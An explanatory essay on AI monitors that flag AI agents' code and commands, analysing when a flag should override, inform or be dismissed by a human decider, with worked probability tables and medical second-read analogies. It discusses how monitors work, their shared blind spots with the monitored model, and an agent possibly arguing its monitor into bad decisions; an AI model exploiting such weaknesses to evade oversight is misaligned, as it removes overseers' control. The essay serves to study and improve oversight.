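# When an AI Monitor's Flag Should Override, Inform or Be Ignored by a Human

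## Monitors, flags and the person who decides

Many software teams now have one AI system write changes to a program and a second AI system check them. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps on its own, changes the code that keeps users logged in to a website. It posts the change as a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect before it joins the shared program. The second system comments on line 142 that the code that renews a session can run at the same moment as a logout, so the session may stay open after the user has left. A red marker labels the problem "Important". The developer in charge has to decide whether to merge the change into the program or hold it back.

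The fault at line 142 is a sample finding from the documentation for *Code Review*, a code-checking tool made by the AI company Anthropic. The agent that wrote the change is the monitored system, the AI system that examined it is the monitor, and the mark it left is a flag. The developer is the decider, the person who makes the final decision on a flagged case. She can rarely tell from the flag alone whether the fault is real, and finding out takes some of the time that the monitor was meant to save.

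*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement with two layers. The task layer contains the AI system that does the work and any people who use it. In the oversight layer around it, one or more people watch the work and intervene when they see a risk. They may use technology such as an AI monitor to help them, but the paper treats oversight as a human activity that doesn't require it.

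Code review offers clear examples, but developers also use monitors elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs, monitors of users' conversations, and monitors of a model's internal computations. Each has known gaps, so a developer may combine several.

### What a flag contains

The simplest flag is a yes or a no. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a monitor examines risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action. If the answer is yes, it reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before making a final decision.

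Other flags carry a grade for confidence or severity, which are easy to confuse. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that scores its confidence out of ten, meaning how likely its verdict is to be correct. Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub, labels each of its comments "High", "Medium" or "Low" for severity, meaning how much harm the fault would do if it were real. The red marker at line 142 shows the developer how severe the fault would be, but not how likely it is to be real.

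The flag does give her a location, so she can read a few lines when she might otherwise have had to read the whole change. She can also expand a section that explains why the monitor marked the line and how it checked the problem. That explanation gives her a claim to test, in this case whether a renewal and a logout can overlap.

### Three ways to treat a flag

A flag *overrides* when it settles the outcome whatever the decider thinks. Auto mode treats some flags this way. If the agent tries to send a user's code or passwords to an outside service, the monitor's design rules out approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls such rules "hard denies": a user who wants the action anyway must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. (Gaube and colleagues use "override" in the opposite direction, for a person who overrules a machine. A person who sets a flag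 aside will be said to *dismiss* it.)

A flag *informs* when the decider weighs it with other evidence, such as test results or her own knowledge of the program. Copilot's reviews work this way by default. GitHub posts them as comments that do not count toward the approvals a pull request needs. Britain's Ministry of Justice has a policy telling its developers that Copilot's feedback is advisory, can be wrong, and does not change the existing approval process. A flag can also inform an AI agent. When an agent in auto mode hands part of its work to a helper agent, the monitor can refuse the handover, but when the results come back it can only attach a warning for the agent that asked for them.

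A flag is *ignored* when the decider sees it and dismisses it, as a developer does when she resolves or hides a comment, or when a filter removes it before anyone sees it. Anthropic's reviewer tests its candidate findings against the actual behaviour of the code and drops those that fail. A team can also tell it to skip certain files or to post no more than five minor points. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's code reviewer, gives the reasoning behind such filters. A finding deserves a developer's attention only if the trouble it can be expected to save exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. When a filter removes a flag, the decision to ignore it rests entirely with whoever set the filter, because the decider never had the chance to judge it.

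The same monitor can be used in any of these ways. Anthropic's reviewer always reports a neutral result to GitHub, so by default its findings never block a merge. A team that wants them to can write a short script that reads the number of "Important" findings and blocks the merge if there are any. Adding the script changes the consequences of the monitor's mistakes and who can correct them, but not the monitor's accuracy.

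Much also depends on whether the monitor's verdict blocks an action that would otherwise go ahead, or releases one that would otherwise wait for a person. A release is in effect a decision not to flag. Wrongly blocking an action causes a delay, which someone usually notices because the work has stopped. But a fault that is wrongly released can stay in use unnoticed, because the person who might have looked at it is no longer asked to.

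For most of the history of pull requests, only people could approve them. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, when the company introduced pull requests in 2008, a change could not be merged until another developer had approved it. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an administrator can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals. The option is off by default, the administrator can limit it to chosen files, and the approval lapses if anyone adds to the change afterwards. Anthropic's own review tool could not approve changes at launch, and the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call".

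Meta has gone further. Adams and colleagues describe its RADAR system, which can merge a code change that no human has reviewed. The AI reviewer must place every part of the change in a category that Meta regards as safe, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk rules out automatic acceptance. The change must also pass other checks, including one based on a separate model's estimate of how likely it is to cause problems in use.

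Some monitors do both jobs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system for agents that work inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. When the agent asks to act outside it, a separate agent approves or denies the request in the user's place. A denial comes with a rationale, which the working agent can use to look for a safer route. In Anthropic's auto mode, too, an agent whose request is denied usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode switches to manual approval by the user.

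### Counting right and wrong flags

Four quantities describe how well a monitor performs, and a table of counts shows how they relate. In this invented example, a monitor reads 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a real fault.

| | Faulty changes | Sound changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all changes that are faulty (50 of 1,000, or 5%). *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty changes that the monitor flags (40 of 50, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of sound changes that it doesn't flag (855 of 950, or 90%). *Precision* is the share of flags that are right (40 of 135, or about 30%). Engineers often call sensitivity "recall", and many of them report error rates instead of sensitivity and specificity. The false negative rate is the share of faulty changes that the monitor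 misses (here 20%), and the false positive rate is the share of sound changes that it flags (here 10%).

In the table, seven in ten flags are wrong, even though the monitor catches 80% of faulty changes and clears 90% of sound ones. Sound changes outnumber faulty ones nineteen to one, so flagging 10% of the sound changes produces more flags than catching 80% of the faulty ones. If the base rate falls to 1% and the monitor stays exactly as good, then of 1,000 changes it flags 8 faulty ones and 99 sound ones, and its precision drops to about 7%. Precision therefore depends on the setting as well as the monitor, and a figure from one company's code may not apply to another's. The likelihood ratio, which compares how often faulty and sound changes are flagged, is eight to one in both cases (80% against 10%).

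When the monitor's verdict can release a change, the relevant row is the one for unflagged changes, where 10 of 865 are faulty, a little over 1%. That improves on the 5% the team started with, but releasing every unflagged change would still put those ten faulty changes into use. The number of faulty changes released depends above all on the monitor's sensitivity, while its specificity determines the number of false alarms and so the burden that blocking places on a team.

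Designers can usually trade missed faults against false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues let OpenAI's reviewer miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers abandon a tool that bothers them too often. For the automatic checks that score a model's code during training, they accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes, since no developer has to read the alarms.

### Second reads by people

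All these counts require knowing which 50 changes were faulty. Professions in which one expert checks another's work have long had to decide how to identify faulty work and how much the second expert should know about the first one's opinion, and they have reached different answers.

The best-known second read in radiology is in breast screening. Two radiologists read the same mammogram, and each decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. In some programmes they read independently, while in others the second radiologist knows what the first concluded. A European Commission guideline document describes settling disagreements either by arbitration, in which a third reader decides, or by discussion until the two radiologists agree. The second radiologist reads the images that the first one passed as well as the suspicious ones, much as a monitor may read every pull request. Later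 evidence usually shows whether the decision was right. A biopsy confirms or rules out cancer in a woman who was called back, and a tumour that appears before the next screening can reveal that the radiologists missed it.

A pathologist diagnoses disease from tissue under a microscope, and a second read means that a colleague examines the same slides. Departments usually ask for one in selected cases, such as a new cancer diagnosis or a patient who moves to another hospital for treatment, and the colleague often knows the first diagnosis. Either of them can return to the slides or order further stains. But they often have no later test to show which of them was right, because the pathologist's report is itself the evidence used to check the radiologist, so they have to rely on expert agreement. Some flags on AI systems can't be settled by a test either. For example, no test shows whether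 "clean up my branches" gave an agent permission to delete them, although one can show whether a renewal and a logout collide.

On appeal, a party who lost in one court asks a higher court to examine the decision. The appeal judges generally work from the written record and the lawyers' arguments and do not hear the witnesses again. They know the outcome and the reasons for it before they begin. A legal rule called the standard of review sets how wrong the decision must look before they may reverse it, which fixes in advance how much weight the earlier judgement gets. Medicine has no close equivalent of this rule. A reversal binds the lower court, so it fully overrides the earlier decision, but no later test comparable to a biopsy shows whether the reversal was right.

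### When both readers are AI systems

The clearest difference is volume. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company by October 2025. If one in a hundred led to a dispute that a person had to settle, there would be more than a thousand disputes a day, spread over many teams. A screening programme can staff a third reader for its disagreements because it knows roughly how many to expect, and because the first two readers are people who can read only so many images.

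AI monitors are also fast. A Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds and one from Anthropic's tool about 20 minutes, while an appeal takes months. In auto mode, the monitor checks a command before it takes effect, so a flag can prevent damage that a later review could only detect. But having a person confirm each flag would slow the agent to a human pace, so teams are tempted to act on flags without human review.

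Two radiologists may have learned from the same textbooks, but they are different people with different careers. At OpenAI, according to Trębacz and colleagues, the same underlying model wrote the code and reviewed it, with a different task in each role. Buying the reviewer from another company does not necessarily solve this. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) point out that two products may run on one model, and that related models, training material or tools could leave author and reviewer with the same blind spots. Statisticians often measure agreement with kappa, a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but the agreement that remains may reflect a shared error.

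Designers can make a monitor somewhat more independent of the agent by limiting what the monitor sees. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the auto mode monitor reads, so that the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. The monitor is then like the radiologist who reads a scan without seeing a colleague's verdict, but the restriction cannot remove a weakness that the agent and monitor both acquired in training.

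The biggest difference is in what the person deciding has seen. A radiologist who arbitrates looks at the mammogram and an appeal judge reads the record, but the person deciding on an AI-written change may not have looked at the code at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most of the AI-written pull requests they collected from GitHub had no recorded review, and that AI systems wrote most of the review comments on the others. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person's capacity to intervene depends on having enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to take it. The developer with the flag at line 142 has the control, since she can merge or refuse the change. But if the flag is also her first sight of the change, she has no judgement of her own to weigh it against, and she is exposed to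 automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over contrary evidence. Until she reads the code, a flag that her team meant as advice may decide whether she merges it.

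## How much a flag should change a decision

Before she reads any code, the developer looking at line 142 has a rough idea of how often the agent's changes are faulty, and her team may know how often the monitor is wrong. She can use these two rates to calculate the probability that the flag is right, then weigh that probability against the consequences of acting or not acting. Doctors have long used the same two steps to decide whether a test result justifies treatment.

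### From a flag to a probability

Suppose an agent asks to run commands on a company's servers, and one command in 1,000 would do real damage. A monitor flags 95% of the harmful commands and 2% of the harmless ones. An engineer reading the same commands recognises 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly objects to 5% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the engineer is no more likely to misjudge a command that the monitor got wrong than any other command of the same kind. In practice, two readers often share errors, and then a flag that the engineer agrees with is weaker evidence of harm than the figures below imply.

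Out of 100,000 commands, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are sound, so the odds of harm are 1 to 999. The monitor flags 95 of the harmful commands and 1,998 of the sound ones. Among flagged commands the odds are therefore 95 to 1,998, or about 1 to 21. The flag has multiplied the odds by 47.5, which is the monitor's likelihood ratio (95% divided by 2%). If the engineer also objects, the odds rise again by her own ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%). If she clears the command, they fall, because she clears only 20% of harmful commands but 95% of sound ones, a ratio of about 0.21. The general rule is:

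posterior odds = prior odds × monitor's likelihood ratio × decider's likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are the odds after both verdicts. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule for a single medical test.

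| Who finds a problem | Harmful commands | Sound commands | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and engineer | 76 | 100 | 43% |
| Monitor only | 19 | 1,898 | 1.0% |
| Engineer only | 4 | 4,895 | 0.08% |
| Neither | 1 | 93,007 | 0.001% |

Before the engineer has looked, a flagged command has a 4.5% chance of being harmful (95 out of 2,093). That is 45 times the base rate, but far lower than most people would guess from a monitor that catches 95% of harmful commands. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave a similar problem to 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test catches every case and has a specificity of 95%. The median answer was 95%,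 but the right answer is 2%.

The same respondents also judged realistic cases, where most of the error was in their estimates before the test. For a woman of 45 with no symptoms or special risk factors, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5%, when the evidence put it at 0.2% to 0.3%. After a positive mammogram, their median estimate was 50%, when the evidence put it at 3% to 9%. Someone who starts with a base rate twenty times too high will likewise overestimate the chance that a monitor's flag is correct, even if they know the monitor's accuracy exactly.

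When a monitor attaches a confidence score, each level of the score has its own likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful commands that receive that score divided by the share of sound commands that do. A team has to measure these shares because a score of 90% may not mean a 90% chance of harm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a common type of classifier that tends to rank cases in the right order but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For such a classifier, Elkan recommends finding the cut-off by testing different values on real cases.

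### From a probability to an action

A 4.5% chance of harm is too small to justify some actions and ample for others. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, here the cost of blocking a sound command, and C_FN the cost of a miss, here the cost of letting a harmful one run. Both are extra costs, measured against what the right decision would have cost in the same case. If the probability of harm is p, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting the command run has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The two are equal when

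p = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Above this action threshold, blocking the command does less expected harm than letting it run, and below it, more. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the formula for medical treatment in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

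The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm takes up half an hour of an engineer's time, and a command could wipe out 100 hours of work. A miss is then 200 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 0.5%. The probability of harm is well above that given the flag alone, and it is still 1.0% after the engineer has examined the flag and rejected it. Her review cannot bring the probability below the threshold, so the flag should override her clearance.

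If the same command could destroy only 25 hours of work, a miss wastes 50 times as much time as a false alarm, and the threshold is about 2.0%. Her reading now matters, because a flag justifies a block if she agrees with it (43%) but not if she rejects it (1.0%). The flag should therefore inform her decision. If the worst outcome is another lost half hour, a miss and a false alarm waste the same amount of time, and the threshold is 50%. Even a flag she agrees with falls short of that, so the flag cannot change the action and the team can ignore it.

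The monitor, the engineer and the commands are equally good or bad in all three cases, so the difference in stakes is enough to justify a different treatment each time. A team therefore can't decide how to treat a monitor's flags from the monitor's accuracy alone, and may need to treat flags from the same monitor differently for different commands. Elkan gives the example of card payments, where a bank may be right to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses it $20 if the payment is legitimate. Approving it loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%.

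### Acting on either flag or on both

A team may prefer a fixed rule to a calculation for every command. The two simplest rules are to block a command if either reader finds a problem, or to block it only if both do. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives formulas for both, assuming independent errors, and collects examples from the Covid-19 pandemic. A study in Santiago, Chile, counted a person as having been infected if any of four tests was positive, while one in Vienna required all three tests to be positive.

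Under the either-flag rule, a harmful command gets through only if both readers miss it. They both miss 5% × 20% = 1% of harmful commands, so the sensitivity is 99%. But a sound command avoids a flag only if both readers clear it (98% × 95% = 93.1%), so the false positive rate is 6.9%. Under the both-flag rule, the sensitivity is 95% × 80% = 76% and the false positive rate is 2% × 5% = 0.1%. The last three columns of the next table give the weighted total of errors over 100,000 commands, counting each false alarm as 1.

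| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Miss costs 200 | Miss costs 50 | Miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either finds a problem | 99% | 6.9% | 7,093 | 6,943 | 6,894 |
| Block whatever the monitor flags | 95% | 2% | 2,998 | 2,248 | 2,003 |
| Block only if both find a problem | 76% | 0.1% | 4,900 | 1,300 | 124 |
| Never block | 0% | 0% | 20,000 | 5,000 | 100 |

The lowest-cost rule in each column agrees with the thresholds. At 200, the monitor's flag determines the decision. At 50, the engineer must agree, and at equal costs the flags are not worth acting on.

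The either-flag rule does worst of the four when a miss is as bad as a false alarm or 50 times as bad, and it beats only inaction when a miss is 200 times as bad. This is because it blocks every command that only the engineer objects to. The monitor has already passed these commands, so fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful, and blocking them all is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 1,220 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for a command that could destroy a company's only copy of its customer records. Böttcher and colleagues note that when two tests both do better than chance, the efficient choices are the either-flag rule, the both-flag rule and one of the tests alone. In this example, that test is the monitor, which catches more harmful commands than the engineer and raises fewer false alarms.

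Some rules fall in between, such as arbitration by a third reader. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* describes another, called "believe the extreme", in which only people whose first result was indeterminate take the second test. If a monitor's confidence score were trustworthy, an engineer could similarly read only the commands with mid-range scores.

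### Delay, reversal and the engineer's time

So far the engineer has read all 100,000 commands. Under the both-flag rule, she can get the same results by reading only the 2,093 that the monitor flagged, because the others will run whatever she thinks of them. The either-flag rule saves her almost no reading, because she has to read the 97,907 commands that the monitor did not flag.

The reviewer has to read 2,093 flags to confirm 76 problems, or about 28 flags for each one. That work is worthwhile only if it can change what the team does. If a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, the team will block every flagged command anyway, so her reading is wasted. If a miss is as bad as 50, her reading reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 2,248 false alarms to 1,300, a saving of about 0.45 of a false alarm for each flag she reads. At half an hour per false alarm, that is less than 14 minutes.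 If a flag takes her longer than that to check, the team does better to block the command without reading it.

The time she spends reading narrows the range in which a flag should inform her decision. If that time didn't matter, the flag should inform her decision whenever a miss was between about 1.3 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If each reading is a quarter as bad as a false alarm, the range shrinks to between about 8 and 72 times. Above that range the team should block the command, and below it the team should let the command run, in both cases without asking her.

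A command that waits an hour for the engineer holds up the agent whether or not it is harmful, so the delay makes every flag more disruptive. When the harm grows by the minute, as it does while an intruder copies files, a miss also does more damage the longer she takes. Böttcher and colleagues observe that running two tests one after the other saves tests, but that when tests are slow it may be better to run both at once. Similarly, an engineer can avoid the delay by starting to read at the same time as the monitor, but she gives up the time she would save by waiting for its result.

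Whether an action can be undone affects the threshold because it changes how much harm a mistake does. If a backup can restore deleted files within an hour, the team loses that hour when the monitor's warning is missed, plus whatever went wrong before anyone noticed. Without a backup, it loses the files. Blocks are usually easier to undo, so a team can split the decision into a one-hour hold, where the flag overrides, and a later decision on whether to refuse the action, which the flag only informs. An unchecked flag with a 4.5% chance of being right justifies the hold if letting a harmful action through would do more than 21 times as much harm as the wait. A final refusal does more harm than a wait if the flag is wrong, so it needs a higher probability, which the engineer can judge after reading the command.

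### When the figures are uncertain

Few teams could put a number on C_FN, and the people who have to deal with a false alarm are often not the people who would suffer from a miss. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the threshold that represents how heavily a particular patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. A patient who weighs the harms of treatment twice as heavily needs double the probability of disease before accepting treatment. An engineer with a deadline and a customer whose data is on the server could differ by much more than a factor of two in how they weigh a false alarm against a miss.

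Nixon and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from the probability, p, rather than setting the harms first and deriving a threshold. They compute (1 − p) / p, which is how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm for action to be worthwhile. In their example, a healthy 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics are justified only if leaving her untreated would be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues consider illness, public health and money in turn, conclude that none makes leaving her untreated nearly 16 times as bad, and recommend waiting.

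If the engineer rejects a flag, it should still override her when a miss is more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm. People who disagree about whether a miss is 300 or 3,000 times as bad can therefore still agree that the flag should override her. Their disagreement affects the decision only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of such a threshold.

The base rate is harder to estimate because it changes. A new version of the agent may make fewer harmful requests, and an attacker may cause many more. If one command in 100 is harmful rather than one in 1,000, a flagged command has a 9% chance of being harmful when the engineer rejects the flag, and the flag should override her even if a miss is only 50 times as bad as a false alarm. When she agrees with the flag, the chance rises to 88%, so flags become informative even if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If the base rate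 falls to one in 10,000, the chance of harm when she rejects a flag drops to 0.1%, and the flag should no longer override her even if a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes, equivalent to multiplying the odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old. It holds only if harmful and sound commands each still look as they did before. An improved agent may well break that condition. If it stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones could be the hardest for a monitor to catch. The monitor's sensitivity would then fall along with the base rate, and the team would have to measure sensitivity again.

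The engineer's estimates of their own error rates may be the least reliable figures. *Are rads overconfident in their mammography skills?* (Yee, 2012) reports on a study by Cook and colleagues, who asked 174 American radiologists to estimate their own performance and compared the answers with their records. About three-quarters were accurate about how many cancers they detected and how many women they called back. Only 19% were accurate about their false positive rate, although 96% said they received audit reports. Software engineers who approve an agent's commands rarely have similar audits, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

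Errors of this size can change how a flag should be treated. The engineer in the example is assumed to recognise 80% of harmful commands. If the true figure is below about 60% and a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, her clearance is such weak evidence that the flag should override it. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the decision depends on her false positive rate, the figure that so few radiologists knew. If that rate is below about 3.8%, her agreement with a flag is enough to justify blocking the command. A team can estimate both rates by slipping commands with known answers in among the real ones.

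### What the engineer knows and the monitor doesn't

The calculation treats the engineer as a second detector that reads the same text as the monitor, but she may know things the text doesn't contain. For example, she may know that the database the agent wants to delete is a test copy, or that a colleague asked for the deletion that morning. Such a fact is further evidence with its own likelihood ratio, and it doesn't have to be strong to change the decision. When a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, the threshold is 0.5%, and a command whose flag she has rejected still has a 1.0% chance of being harmful. One extra fact that is a little over twice as common among sound commands as among harmful ones would bring that chance below the threshold. This is the best argument for leaving her some discretion even where the flag would otherwise override her judgment.

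Her knowledge helps only if she uses it as the company would want. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an organisation that can act on an algorithm's prediction or hand the decision to someone who has private information but perhaps different aims. Handing it over is best only when the organisation would have made the same choice with the same information. An engineer who will miss a deadline if the command doesn't run may choose differently than her company would. Xu also shows that requiring a human in the loop can make decisions worse than having none. This is a theorem about a simplified model, not a measurement of how often it happens in practice.

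Psychologists have long compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules, and the experts have rarely predicted better. *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of university lecture notes, summarises a review by Grove and colleagues. The statistical method predicted better in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and the clinicians predicted better in only 8. The only consistent feature of those 8 was that the clinicians had more data than the formula. This gives some support to the case for discretion, but across all the studies the amount of data available to the clinician made no difference, and the statistical method's lead was larger where the clinicians had interviewed the person.

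*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) similarly concludes that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people usually override it in the wrong cases. For example, American judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. Higher detention rates alone don't show that the judges were wrong, since they may have weighed the risks differently or known something about the defendants that the algorithm didn't. But the paper also cites experiments in which researchers could check the predictions, and these suggest that people do tend to override the advice in the wrong cases.

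The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an engineer does when a flag informs the decision.

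The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (−0.54). One of the experiments in the analysis used the same interface and equally accurate AI on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, which would explain why people who are weak at a monitor's task are poor at judging a strong monitor's flags.

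Those experiments date from before mid-2023, and most used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, using AI agents for nearly all the searching and reading. They report 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test.

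Neither analysis weighs a miss as 50 false alarms, so a team can't use either one to decide how to treat a particular flag. They also don't show that a second opinion must do harm. In the worked example, the engineer is worse than the monitor in both respects, yet her readings still cut the weighted error total from 2,248 to 1,300, because the both-flag rule gives her verdict the right weight. People in the experiments mostly had to work out that weight themselves, case by case. A team whose monitor is more accurate than its engineer can spare her that task by fixing the rule in advance. She would then report what she sees in the command, and could set a flag aside on her own only by naming a fact that the monitor lacked and a colleague could check.

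## Agreement between readers and the errors they share

The worked example assumed that the monitor and the engineer make their mistakes independently. A team might try to test this by counting how often the two agree, but the count is easy to misread.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two readers examine the same 1,000 outputs of an AI system. Both flag the same 5, each flags 15 more that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 965.

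| | Second reader flags | Second reader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| First reader passes | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They give the same verdict on 970 outputs, so their raw agreement is 97%. Yet when one of them flags an output, the other flags it only a quarter of the time. Cohen's kappa brings this out by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

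kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement the readers would reach if each assigned the same number of flags at random. Each flags 2% of the outputs, so by chance both would flag 0.04% (2% × 2%) and both would pass 96.04% (98% × 98%). These add up to a p_e of 96.08%, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

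Raw agreement is so much higher than kappa because flags are rare. Two readers who each pass 98% of outputs will agree on about 96% of them by chance. That leaves only 4 percentage points for improvement, and these two readers agreed less than one point more often than chance. If each had flagged half the outputs, the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94.

*Towards a New Standard* tested a microscope for examining tissue during breast cancer surgery. Two pathologists agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a specimen contained a tumour, for a kappa of 0.94. They agreed 98.6% of the time on whether the specimen was suitable for examination, but that kappa was only 0.65. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 53% on the first question and 96% on the second, so both pathologists must have put nearly all the specimens in the same category, either suitable or unsuitable.

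Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more readers by averaging agreement over all pairs of verdicts on each case. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing verdicts and graded scales, where a team may want to count "High" against "Medium" as a smaller disagreement than "High" against "Low". El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) used both measures in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*. They asked 13 British and Irish specialists whether ten deliberately difficult breast biopsies showed atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal but are not cancer. The specialists' raw agreement was 64%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22. After two meetings, which some of them missed, raw agreement rose to 77%, with an alpha of 0.48.

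Readers can agree more without being more accurate. In one of the ten cases, 10 of the 13 specialists saw atypia before the meetings but only 3 of 9 did afterwards, and at most one of those majorities was right. The table of 1,000 outputs doesn't show how accurate the readers are either. Kappa is 0.23 if the 35 outputs flagged by at least one reader are the only faulty ones, so that every flag is right and each reader catches 20 of the 35 faults. It is also 0.23 if all 35 are sound and every flag is wrong. Two copies of one monitor that flag the same 20 sound outputs have a kappa of 1, although none of their flags is right.

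### When experts disagree about the right answer

Measuring accuracy requires a right answer for each case, and sometimes only experts can supply it. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared practising pathologists' diagnoses with those of experts. Three leading specialists diagnosed 240 breast biopsies separately, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy. Each of 115 practising American pathologists then diagnosed 60 of the biopsies, using one slide per biopsy. They matched the reference in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, but the rate varied greatly by diagnostic category.

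| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who matched it | More severe diagnosis | Less severe diagnosis | Specialists who matched it before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

DCIS consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. For invasive cancer, the pathologists did almost as well as the specialists. For atypia, fewer than half of the pathologists' readings matched the reference, and one in five of the specialists' first readings differed from it. When some pathologists reread the same slides at least nine months later, their two readings agreed only 53% of the time for atypia.

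The sample contained an unusually large share of difficult cases. In the normal mix of biopsies from American women in their fifties, such a panel would confirm an estimated 92% of diagnoses, though only about 38% of diagnoses of atypia. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* describes a review of 27 studies in which pathologists mistook at most about 3% of benign lesions for DCIS in random, consecutive or stratified samples, but up to 34% in samples of cases sent for a second opinion. A disagreement rate measured on disputed outputs is likewise a poor guide to how a monitor will perform on routine ones.

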